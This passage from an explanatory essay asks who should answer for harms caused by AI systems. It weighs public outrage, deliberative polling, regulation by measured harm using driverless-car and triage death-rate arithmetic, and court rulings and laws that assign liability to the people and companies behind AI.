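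Lima and colleagues also found that the blame people directed at AI systems depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine, and barely on how unfair or harmful the decision was. An official who counted angry comments about "the AI" would therefore learn more about the commenters' views on blaming machines than about the accident. Killoran and Park's proposal partly avoids this problem because it relies on the reasons people give rather than on how angry they are.

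A more serious weakness is that the method cannot be applied when people stay silent. Potter explains that the lawsuit's "90% error rate" is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If an insurer issued 100,000 denials, at those rates 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win, leaving the other 99,800 denials unchecked. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

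Patients in Medicare Advantage plans often don't challenge refusals of care. By Potter's figures, which cover decisions made with and without AI, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, leaving some 2.8 million unchallenged, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Many patients will have been too ill to appeal or won't have known that they could, and those who don't know that software was involved cannot complain about it. The public also seems to react weakly to discrimination by algorithms, so officials who waited for outrage could miss it. To help find the harms that go unreported, a regulator could have doctors review a random sample of unchallenged denials. It could use complaints to decide where to look and the sample to estimate how serious the problem is.

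### Checking public attitudes against ethical theories

Even a correct diagnosis does not settle what the law should do. If investigators establish that the hospital stopped its nurses from overriding the ranking, legislators still have to decide how severely to treat it. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a procedure for such questions. They adapt it from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people should adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two agree, a state now known as reflective equilibrium. Rawls's method is mainly for an individual thinking about ethics. Theirs starts from the judgments of the public and ends with a policy:

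1. Researchers ask a large number of people about concrete cases.
2. They screen the answers. They discard those that change with irrelevant wording, check that the sample represents the population, and where possible compare what people say with what they do.
3. Where feasible, smaller groups of citizens discuss the issue in depth.
4. Policymakers, advised by ethicists, lawyers and other experts, compare the attitudes that remain with the leading ethical theories and accepted principles.
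5. They recommend a policy, which elected politicians can accept or reject.

Policymakers should ignore a public attitude that conflicts with most reasonable ethical theories, however popular it is. If several theories support an attitude, there is a strong case for letting it shape policy. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no formula for attitudes that fit some theories but conflict with others, but they think public opinion should count for more in those cases than where ethicists agree.

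The procedure deals well with prejudice, which is a problem for Robinson's empirical desert. No serious ethical theory would justify punishing a company more harshly for being foreign, so policymakers should disregard a public wish to do so. They could still act on the public's belief that a hospital deserves more blame if it ignored warnings, because most theories can accommodate that belief.

The bioethicist John Harris called it "useless" to collect public preferences about whom driverless cars should spare. Savulescu and colleagues reply that ethical theories contradict one another, and that philosophers' intuitions also shift with the wording of a case. Relying on philosophers alone would replace the tyranny of the majority with that of an unusual few. A referendum would give the public more direct control, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically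 and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums are often too coarse to capture people's reasons. Savulescu is not a neutral judge of his own method, but according to a job notice that Bauer (2026) posted on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, it has official backing in Singapore, where he co-leads a national research programme that is based on it and includes AI.

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues suggested a more mechanical way to combine ethical principles with public opinion. Researchers write short cases in which values conflict, ask the public to choose, and use machine learning to extract a compact principle that fits the choices. For AI harms, the cases might vary whether the hospital had received warnings and whether nurses could override the ranking. The result might be a rule such as "the hospital pays most when it prevented an override". A legislator can read and criticise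 such a rule more easily than a table of survey results. But the rule will reproduce the public's prejudices if the cases allow those prejudices to affect the choices, so it matters a great deal which features the researchers vary.

### Whom should a driverless car spare?

Awad also led the Moral Machine survey, which Savulescu and colleagues use to demonstrate their procedure. People around the world gave some 40 million answers to dilemmas in which a driverless car had to hit one group or another. They were saying in advance how to program a car, not blaming anyone for a crash, but their answers test the procedure because they conflicted with expert advice. They most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people of high status, people of healthy weight and women.

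In 2017, by contrast, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry ruled out any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Savulescu and colleagues compare the public's preferences with three ethical theories. They include a preference for sparing people without disabilities, which the Moral Machine did not test but other research has found. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. Contractualists, in Rawls's version, ask which rule people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Kantians, whose view the German commission reflects, hold that every person has an equal dignity that nobody may trade away.

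| Preference | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Kantians | Who should yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | Accept | Accept | Reject, on a strict reading | Strict Kantians |
| Women over men | Reject | Reject | Reject | The public |
| Young over old | Accept | Probably accept if the age gap is large | Reject | Unsettled |
| Non-disabled over disabled | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps accept for the most severe disabilities | Reject | Unsettled |

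The public should clearly yield on whether a person's sex should count, but Savulescu and colleagues agree with the public that the number of lives should. They cite another study in which 107 of 109 participants would save five lives rather than one, and the other two would toss a coin. The disagreement with the German commission is smaller than this suggests, because its rules also accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable. The commission did not allow a car to sacrifice people who had no part in creating the danger.

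Age is the hardest case. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that large age differences might count and small ones might not. On that view, a car could spare a ten-year-old over an eighty-year-old but should treat a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old alike.

The commission still had good reasons to keep its position. The preference for the young was much weaker in the mainly Asian group of countries, which makes it a weak basis for a general rule, and a car's cameras may misjudge a pedestrian's age. The result also depends on who picks the theories. Two of the three in the table can favour people with more years ahead of them, and replacing one of those two with another egalitarian theory would shift the result towards the commission's position.

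The survey only partly passes the screening step. Participants chose to take part, and most were young, educated men. Savulescu and colleagues are reassured that preferences hardly differed between demographic groups within the sample, but that is weak evidence about people who would never visit the survey's website. What people say may also differ from what they do. In earlier research by the same group, 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. Yet they rated their willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice them at 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect them and their families.

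### What citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls have found

In a citizens' assembly or jury, a small group that resembles the population questions experts and makes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a larger group before and after such discussions to see whether opinions change. Several recent events of this kind have dealt with AI.

An Irish jury of 24 people considered AI in healthcare from September to December 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reported that the jury made 25 recommendations, called for strong legislation, and held that AI in healthcare "should always work alongside humans". The hospital in the triage case would have trouble defending its instruction to nurses before such a jury. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's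 *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents these alongside a survey of 734 residents. The organisers found that people used AI heavily despite serious concerns about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run larger events. For the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in October 2025. The lab compared them with control groups, which helps separate the effects of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway. *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026) describes another forum, on how AI agents should behave, with 503 participants from the United States and India.

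The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported some substantial shifts in opinion at an earlier forum on chatbots, which it ran with Meta. For example, people who had never used chatbots were at first much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive, but the gaps between the two groups generally narrowed as each moved towards the other. A regulator who relied on the first survey would have overestimated how deeply the two groups disagreed.

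None of these groups met to decide who was at fault for a particular harm. Their conclusions bear on the standards hospitals and developers should meet, and only indirectly on how to divide blame when someone falls short. The smallest groups are valuable for the reasons and proposals they produce, but they cannot measure national opinion, since each member made up about 4% of the Irish jury.

### Cost, capture and delay

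Deliberation takes more time and money than an ordinary poll, because organisers have to recruit people, brief them and take up days of their time. No regulator could convene an assembly after every accident. Supporters can answer that one assembly could settle a general question, such as whether hospitals may forbid staff to override software, and officials could then apply the answer to hundreds of cases.

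The organisers may also steer the result, since they choose the questions, the briefing material and the experts. For the forum on AI agents, Stanford University's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* names Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as members of the group that would gather the public's views, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. Companies that sell AI agents have more interest in asking how an agent should request permission than in asking who should pay when it does damage. An independent university can limit their influence, especially if it publishes the briefing material and lets critics help write the questions. For questions of liability, though, it would be safer if the organising group excluded companies that might have to pay. A parliament could convene the assembly instead, and Irish Legal News reported that an Irish parliamentary committee has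 recommended one on AI policy and ethics.

Robinson's supporters object for a different reason. They want the law to match what the whole public thinks is deserved, and forty assembly members who have spent several days with experts may no longer think like everyone else. Publishing their reasons may persuade some of the public, but a grieving family that hears an assembly has approved a mild penalty may conclude that the assembly was wrong.

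Delay matters most right after an accident. The Irish jury took about four months, and the nH Predict case has gone on for three years without a judgment. The regulator in the triage case has days to decide whether to switch the system off. An assembly could help only if it had already met and agreed on a rule. The rule might be, for instance, that the regulator should suspend a system when its death rate exceeds that of nurses working alone, and otherwise leave it running under closer supervision. The regulator could then act at once and explain the decision to an angry city by citing a rule that ordinary citizens had helped write before anyone knew who would die.

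## The case for regulating by measured harm

Some people think a regulator should decide when to suspend the triage system by comparing deaths, injuries and losses with and without it. In their view, the regulator doesn't need a citizens' assembly to make this decision and should not take public anger into account.

In the triage example, at the invented error rates given earlier, an emergency department that sees 50,000 patients a year will lose 25 of them to misjudgements without the system and 15 with it. Switching the system off for a year would lead to ten more deaths. Nobody would protest on behalf of those ten, because nobody could tell which patients the software would have saved, whereas the families of the 15 know whom they have lost. An official guided by anger will therefore tend to protect people whose deaths would make news over others whose lives matter just as much.

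### How alarm misdirects regulators

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that public alarm leads regulators to focus on the wrong dangers. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with its own experts' rankings. The public worried most about problems like radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, which the experts did not rate as high risks. The experts gave a high rating to radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, but the public ranked it near the bottom. The agency noted with concern that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's ranking.

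Sunstein blames much of this on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. In Slovic's experiments, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimated deaths from diabetes and asthma. The shortcut often works, but it fails when the news covers one kind of death far more than another.

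Alarm can also reinforce itself. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe two processes that could follow the death in the waiting room. People who know nothing about triage software may infer from their neighbours' alarm that it is dangerous, and a doctor who thinks it is safe may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Both make the belief that the software is dangerous look more widely shared, so people talk about it more and recall the death more easily. Some groups set off such cascades deliberately. Environmental groups publicise disasters to win tighter regulation, and companies publicise enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein accept that these campaigns can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

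They propose more protection for civil servants from mass demands for new rules, more scientific review, and a public database of risks. Elected politicians react to alarm, and officials use the same mental shortcuts as everyone else, so Sunstein wants institutions that make officials look at the numbers. He is sympathetic to Judge Stephen Breyer's proposal for a body of specialists who would move money from small risks to large ones, subject to democratic override. A similar AI regulator might have to publish a comparison of death rates before it could suspend a hospital's software for more than a few days.

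### Outrage and the size of penalties

Sunstein makes a parallel argument about punishment. He thinks people rely on moral heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes misfire. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) looks back on experiments on punitive damages that he ran with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others. People who felt more outraged by a company's conduct wanted to punish it more severely. They largely agreed when they rated outrage and punishment on a short numerical scale, which supports Robinson's claim that people share intuitions about desert. But they disagreed wildly when they had to turn those ratings into dollars.

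Discussion made the awards larger. In a study of about 3,000 people, participants first gave their own judgments and then reached a unanimous verdict in groups of six. In a case about a defective yacht, the median award was $450,000 among individuals and $1,000,000 among juries. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favoured beforehand. This concern applies more to juries than to citizens' assemblies, whose members hear from experts and don't have to agree on a sum.

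Participants also awarded the same punitive damages whether a wrong was likely or unlikely to be detected, and most rejected the idea of adjusting penalties for the chance of detection. That chance matters a great deal for deterrence. If only one victim in ten obtains compensation, a company that pays each successful claimant's loss pays for a tenth of the harm it does, and courts would have to award ten times the loss to make carelessness unprofitable.

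Regulating by measured harm can be harsher on companies than public anger would be. Very few patients appealed UnitedHealth's refusals of care. If a court found that an insurer had wrongly refused care to thousands of people who never complained, someone who cared only about preventing harm might want a much larger penalty than an outraged jury would choose. They would penalize the insurer because penalizing its software would not deter anyone.

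### Kahan's objection

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks Sunstein mistakes disagreements about values for mistakes about facts. In *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to a later book by Sunstein on the same theme, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue that people form beliefs about risk that fit and reinforce their cultural worldviews, so fears that look irrational often express a view of a good society. If so, leaving the decision to cost-benefit experts would remove those values from the law along with any errors. Slovic joined this reply even though Sunstein had based much of his case on Slovic's experiments. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) add that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids officials to dismiss public perceptions of risk as failures of reasoning.

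Suppose two people want the hospital to abandon its AI triage system. One believes that it kills more patients than nurses do. The other accepts the death rates but thinks a sick person is entitled to be seen by a human. Regulators can answer only the first objection with death rates. Sunstein could agree, since he wants regulators to respond to "people's values, not to their errors" and accepts that some deaths deserve extra attention.

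The remaining dispute is whether officials can tell values from errors. If Kahan is right, the person who wants a human to look at every patient will also tend to doubt the hospital's figures, and an expert who likes technology will tend to trust them. This is a reason to check the figures more carefully, perhaps with reviewers who disagree about AI, but not to ignore them, because the ten patients die whatever anyone's worldview is.

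Kahan has also suggested what may be the best defence of Sunstein's programme. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Balkinization, 2005), he argues that the technical language of costs and benefits helps to avoid conflict, because people who would never agree on what makes a good society may still accept a rule that saves lives. This defence is weaker for AI as long as Democrats and Republicans both want more regulation, as they did in the Annenberg survey, although party is not the same as worldview.

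*Risk and Reason*, a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of another of Sunstein's books, points out that even if he is right about the public, he must also show that the cost-benefit experts are right.

### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI concerns driverless cars. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

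In simplified form, the deaths in any year are:

deaths = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

M is the miles people travel by car, s is the share of those miles in automated cars, h is deaths per mile with human drivers, and a is deaths per mile in automated cars. All four can change from year to year. Kalra and Groves varied how quickly people adopted the cars, how quickly the cars improved, how far people drove and how safe other cars became. They ran 500 scenarios, setting early release in 2020, and added up the deaths under each policy.

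In the short term, releasing automated cars early usually saved more lives than waiting. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release saves lives because the cars start preventing deaths sooner and because driving on real roads helps developers improve them faster. Kalra compared the cars to new human drivers, whom the law allows on the road while they are still learning.

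The conclusion depends on people using the cars and on regulators knowing that they are 10% safer. Kalra told Transport Topics that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate this (*Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*). The same article raised the possibility of the technology being "put on ice for 20 years".

The calculation is now mainly of historical interest. Ordinary buyers could not get a fully driverless car in 2020. Companies instead gained experience on real roads by running robotaxis, which are driverless taxis, in selected cities. John Stossel's July 2026 column in Reason, *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People*, puts robotaxi use at 500,000 trips a week, up from 50,000 two years earlier. He also cites insurance figures showing 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo, the largest operator, than for human-driven cars. Injury claims are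 not deaths, and Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies' cars. But regulators assessing Waymo must now decide how fast to expand a service that appears much safer than human drivers, whereas Kalra and Groves asked about cars that were barely safer.

Stossel argues that politicians who delay such cars "have blood on their hands". One of his sources supports this by attributing 94% of accidents to human error. The comparison of actual claims is much better evidence, because the 94% figure is a poor estimate of what automation could prevent. Removing the driver doesn't remove every other cause of a crash, and automated cars can crash in new ways.

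### How safe people want the cars to be

Experiments suggest that many people would refuse to ride in the cars that Kalra and Groves wanted to allow.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2019) | 499 residents of Tianjin, China | Acceptable risk of death in traffic | Automated cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones |
| Shariff and colleagues (2021), first study | 1,745 Americans | Share of the average driver's accidents a car must avoid before they would ride in it | 11% would ride in a car that was 10% safer |
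| Shariff and colleagues, second study | 896 Americans | Share of drivers the car must outperform | Most thresholds higher for automated cars than for human drivers |
| Shariff and colleagues, third study | 1,925 Americans | Share of drivers the car must outperform | 79% for automated cars, 68% for human drivers |

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked half their participants about human-driven cars and half about automated ones. Each person saw various death rates and rated them "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers then compared the death rates at which the two kinds of car were equally accepted. Automated cars had to be four to five times as safe, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. That is close to the lower of the two standards that Kalra and Groves argued against waiting for. Half the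 participants hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. The participants were a convenience sample from one city, and the researchers called the results "not conclusive" in an interview titled *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested two explanations. The first is that people overestimate their own driving. In the first study, the median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Someone who believes this has little reason to switch to a car that is 10% safer than average, and participants who rated their own driving highly did demand safer cars. The second explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a human. It would explain why people set a higher threshold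 for an automated taxi than for a human taxi driver.

The third study cast doubt on the first explanation. The researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves, and those participants lowered their estimate of their own driving, on average, from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became more willing to ride with other human drivers, but their demands of automated cars hardly changed. Overconfidence may therefore go along with high standards for automated cars without being the main cause of them.

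Shariff and colleagues suggest that betrayal also matters, because people react especially badly when something meant to protect them hurts them. In earlier experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, participants awarded more damages for a fire that a smoke alarm started than for one that a refrigerator started. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. A company that sells automated cars mainly on safety may therefore provoke more anger when one kills someone.

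These results are about hypothetical rides, and people may change their minds after a few trips. Someone who wouldn't get into a car may also still think the law should allow it on the road. The growth in robotaxi trips shows that many people will ride in driverless cars, but not that they would accept one only 10% safer than a human driver.

### The arithmetic of backlash

Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year when people do all the driving, and automated cars then take over 10% of the miles, on which human drivers would have caused 4,000 deaths. If the automated cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile, 3,200 people die on those miles instead, and the cars save 800 lives a year.

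If a shocking crash leads to a backlash that halves the use of automated cars, they save only 400 lives a year, and the other 400 people they would have saved die in ordinary crashes that get little attention. With cars that cut deaths per mile by 90%, the same backlash would lead to 1,800 more deaths a year. Any of the thousands of deaths involving the original, slightly safer cars could set off a backlash, even though the cars save lives overall.

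So even a regulator who cares only about the number of deaths has to predict how people will react. Suppose that stopping all automated cars for a month after the crash, while investigators publish what happened, would make the public less likely to turn against them. The pause would cause about 67 extra deaths, while a backlash that halved use for a year would cause 400. On average, the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of that backlash by more than about 17 percentage points. But the regulator should refuse a public demand for a permanent ban, which would cause 800 extra deaths a year, twice as many as the backlash.

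Sunstein agrees that policy should follow actual risk most of the time, but he thinks a regulatory system needs public confidence to work, even when a lack of confidence is not fully rational. Confidence is easier to lose than to regain. When Slovic asked people about 45 imaginary news events concerning nuclear power, bad news such as an accident in another state affected their trust much more than good news such as a year without safety problems. It may therefore be easier to prevent a backlash than to reverse one.

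The size of any real backlash is uncertain. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) named overreaction to accidents as an obstacle to adoption. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla. Yet robotaxis later spread. A regulator who gives in to every wave of anger because it might cause a lasting backlash is letting public anger set policy without predicting whether the backlash would last.

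### Who bears the risk, and who counts it

An average can hide a serious unfairness. In the example, the 4,000 people whom human drivers would have killed might be 3,200 people in cars and 800 pedestrians. Automated cars might instead kill 2,200 people in cars and 1,000 pedestrians. That would be 800 fewer deaths overall, but 200 more pedestrian deaths. The triage system could have the same fault. If its developer trained it mostly on men's records, it might save more patients overall but miss more heart attacks in women.

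Supporters can reply that regulators should count deaths separately for each group, which would reveal the problem. Regulators could then require the developer to fix it or refuse to let any group become worse off. This is a good answer, but a regulator who accepts more deaths overall to protect pedestrians is applying a principle of fairness as well as counting deaths, and the public might reasonably have a say in that principle.

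Another objection is about consent. A passenger chooses to enter a robotaxi, but the pedestrian it hits never agreed to share the road with it. Supporters reply that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk or tired human drivers either, and that banning a safer car exposes them to more danger without asking them. This reply works well for roads, where everyone has to live under the same rule. It is weaker for a hospital, which could tell patients about the triage system and let those who object see a nurse first. The hospital can easily do this if few patients object, but if many do, nurses may have less time for everyone else, and the hospital will have to decide how many additional deaths it will accept to let patients choose.

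Early data on rare harms can also mislead. Suppose human drivers cause one death every 80 million miles and a new automated fleet drives 80 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about 37% of the time. That chance falls to 5% at roughly 240 million miles. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that reliable comparisons could require billions of miles, with the most needed to detect small improvements. A regulator who insists on such proof before allowing the cars on the road may therefore never get it.

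The usual answer is to start with a small fleet, use events that are more common, such as injuries and insurance claims, as early evidence, and expand as results come in. This is sensible, but common accidents may not predict rare disasters. A fleet could have very few minor collisions and still share a software fault that makes every car fail in the same unusual conditions. Regulators would need to test for such faults directly and be able to stop the whole fleet quickly.

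Finally, companies collect much of the data and benefit when it looks good. The safety engineer Philip Koopman treats control over deployment as the most important ethical issue for automated vehicles. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, slides on Koopman (2023), the question is "Who decides 'safe enough' based on what data?" A company might count only the crashes it considers its fault, or compare new cars on easy roads with old cars on all roads.

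Regulators who rely on measured harm can require companies to report every serious incident, give independent researchers access to the records, and check the results against insurance claims and hospital admissions. Without such powers, a regulator who disregards public anger may end up relying on the company's version of events. Kuran and Sunstein point out that public campaigns can expose neglected problems. Outrage over one death can therefore be a good reason to demand the company's records, even when it is a bad reason to ban the product.

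## The case for holding only people and companies to account

Death rates can help a regulator decide whether to leave the triage system on, but not who should answer for the patients it misjudges. Many philosophers, lawyers and legislators think only people and companies should ever be held to account. They think blaming the software is a mistake, and they want the law to correct that mistake by making those who built the system, or told nurses to follow it, explain themselves and pay.

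### The computer as scapegoat

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account, and gave four reasons. So many people work on a program that it is hard to find the one at fault. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, and software companies use licence terms to disclaim liability for what they sell. People also use the computer itself as a scapegoat.

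*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) updates this argument for systems that learn from data. Computers have taken over work that people in responsible positions used to do, so when something goes wrong, a computer is in the position the responsible person used to hold. Once people have blamed the computer, they have an explanation, and they tend to underestimate the part that humans played. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helped to cause the death but had no intentions.

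The comparison is imperfect because someone aims a bullet, whereas nobody aimed the triage system at this patient. Cooper and colleagues accept that a learning system can be said to choose, though without the deliberate intention that moral agency requires. Somebody also chose to use the system, but if it kills fewer patients than nurses working alone, that choice may have been right and the hospital may deserve no blame for it. Cooper and colleagues note that the duty to answer for a death can fall on whoever can afford to compensate victims or can explain what happened. The hospital could therefore still have to answer for this one, but Danaher's retribution gap would remain.

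### The liability shield

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would make good any damage they caused. Later that year the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied that such a status would mostly protect the people behind the robots. They did not say that machines could never be legal persons. A legal person is anything to which a legal system gives rights and duties, which is why a company can be one without having a mind. Their objection was practical:

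1. A company gives its riskiest work to a robot that is a legal person.
2. The robot injures someone, who then has a claim against the robot.
3. The company is a separate legal person, so the claim does not reach it.
4. The robot has little money, and a court cannot usefully jail it or shame it.
5. The victim goes unpaid, and the company has less reason to be careful next time.

They pointed to the International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up to control the tin market. The Council ran up debts, and when the price of tin collapsed, it could not pay them. Its creditors sued the governments, but the House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. Suppose the triage system were an electronic person with $30,000 in its account. A family that won $100,000 would collect $30,000, and the next family would collect nothing.

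Legislators could avoid this by making the developer insure the system or keep its account funded. Victims would then be compensated, but with the developer's money, and a law that made the developer liable would have the same result. Courts can also sometimes "pierce the veil" and make the owners of a legal person pay its debts, but they seldom do, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant thought that an autonomous robot might have nobody behind it to hold liable.

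A developer can already limit what it pays victims by putting a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets, and denying legal status to machines wouldn't prevent this. Legislators who want victims paid would therefore need rules on insurance or on parent companies, whether or not they grant machines legal status.

### From "the system decided" to an unexamined choice

It would take legislation to make a machine a legal person, but people talk about machines as if they were persons every day. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, argues that such wording blurs responsibility when it gets into policy. Applied to the death in the waiting room, the argument runs like this:

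1. The hospital's report states that "the system decided the patient could wait".
2. That sentence merges two events. The software produced a rank, and the hospital had arranged for nurses to treat the rank as final.
3. Readers take the rank for a judgement and ask what was wrong with the system's judgement.
4. They don't ask who picked the training records, who set the cut-off for "critical", or why nurses couldn't change the order.
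5. The people who made those choices never have to defend them, and the next hospital repeats them.

Brookings would use "decide" only for what people and institutions do, and would say that software "scores", "ranks" or "classifies". A statute would name the contractor that runs a face-matching algorithm, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match, instead of referring to AI that "verifies identity". The hospital's report might then read, "We told our nurses to follow the software's ranking, and we did not let them change it", and readers would want to know why the hospital made that rule.

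*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes an episode that fits the argument. In January 2026 it became widely known that people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and girls. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC reported that it was fixing "lapses" in its safeguards. xAI had announced neither an apology nor a fix. It had sent Reuters a three-word brush-off, and Grok had generated the apology after a user asked for one. The coverage gave readers reason to think that the company had admitted a failure and was dealing with it. Reuters later amended its story. A single episode can't show how common this mistake is.

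The doubtful part of the argument is the move from the third step to the fourth. People may be curious about a system's errors and still want to know who bought it, and only experiments can show whether interest in one reduces interest in the other. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley doubts that people or companies can effectively hide behind software. When a big company's program causes problems, critics can identify the company and put pressure on it, and the company can reprogram the software. All of this is harder when thousands of anonymous individuals cause the problems.

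Human-like wording does not always help the company. In the nH Predict case, the patients allege that "the software decided", and the insurer denies it. A judge who insisted that only people can decide might end up adopting the insurer's version.

Brookings expects precise wording to help only "at the margin" and points out that many state laws already name who must test and monitor a system. When a law does this, its choice of verbs matters much less.

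### The view in law

Legislators and courts have mostly refused to treat AI as a separate culprit, but they differ in how much they help the victim.

| Law or ruling | Status in early December 2026 | Who pays | What a claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia | Decided in February 2024 | The airline that used the chatbot | The airline carelessly gave misleading information, and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money |
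| AB 316, California | In force since January 2026 | Any developer, modifier or user of the AI who is liable under existing law | Whatever existing law requires, usually carelessness and a causal link to the harm |
| Laws denying AI personhood in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee | Enacted | Whoever is liable under existing law | Whatever existing law requires |
| Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries | Interim injunction of May 2026; not final when Google announced an appeal in June | Google, in fines to the state if it repeats the claims | The summary contains a damaging falsehood; no proof of carelessness for an injunction |
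| EU Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 | The software's manufacturer, or often the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU | A defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have been a careless provider or user of the AI | Carelessness and damage; courts could have presumed a causal link |

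In the Air Canada case, a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts, but this one will probably discourage other airlines from making the same argument.

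In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues from such cases that an AI agent counts as the agent of whoever deploys it, so a company that would be liable for a human writer's errors should also be liable for its software's errors. Comparing the software to a human makes the company more accountable here, but the comparison has limits as a legal test. Courts usually hold employers liable for employees who were careless, and it is unclear what it would mean for a ranking program to take care.

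The Munich court reached a similar result without the comparison. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the court held Google directly liable. Google had long had some protection in Germany for results that merely point to other people's pages. According to *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (PPC Land), the court refused to extend that protection because the summaries used their own wording and contained claims found in no source, and because victims would otherwise have no remedy. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the court also rejected the argument that users can check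 the answers for themselves.

If the ruling survives, it could be expensive for Google. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The estimate assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number must be lower, and most errors harm nobody. Google would still have a strong reason to make fewer errors.

California's AB 316 is meant to stop defendants from using AI as a scapegoat. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still make other arguments, including that they could not have foreseen the harm. The developer of the triage system could not tell a Californian jury that the software acted on its own, but it could still say that no careful developer would have predicted this ranking. AB 316 therefore leaves open a gap similar to Matthias's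 responsibility gap.

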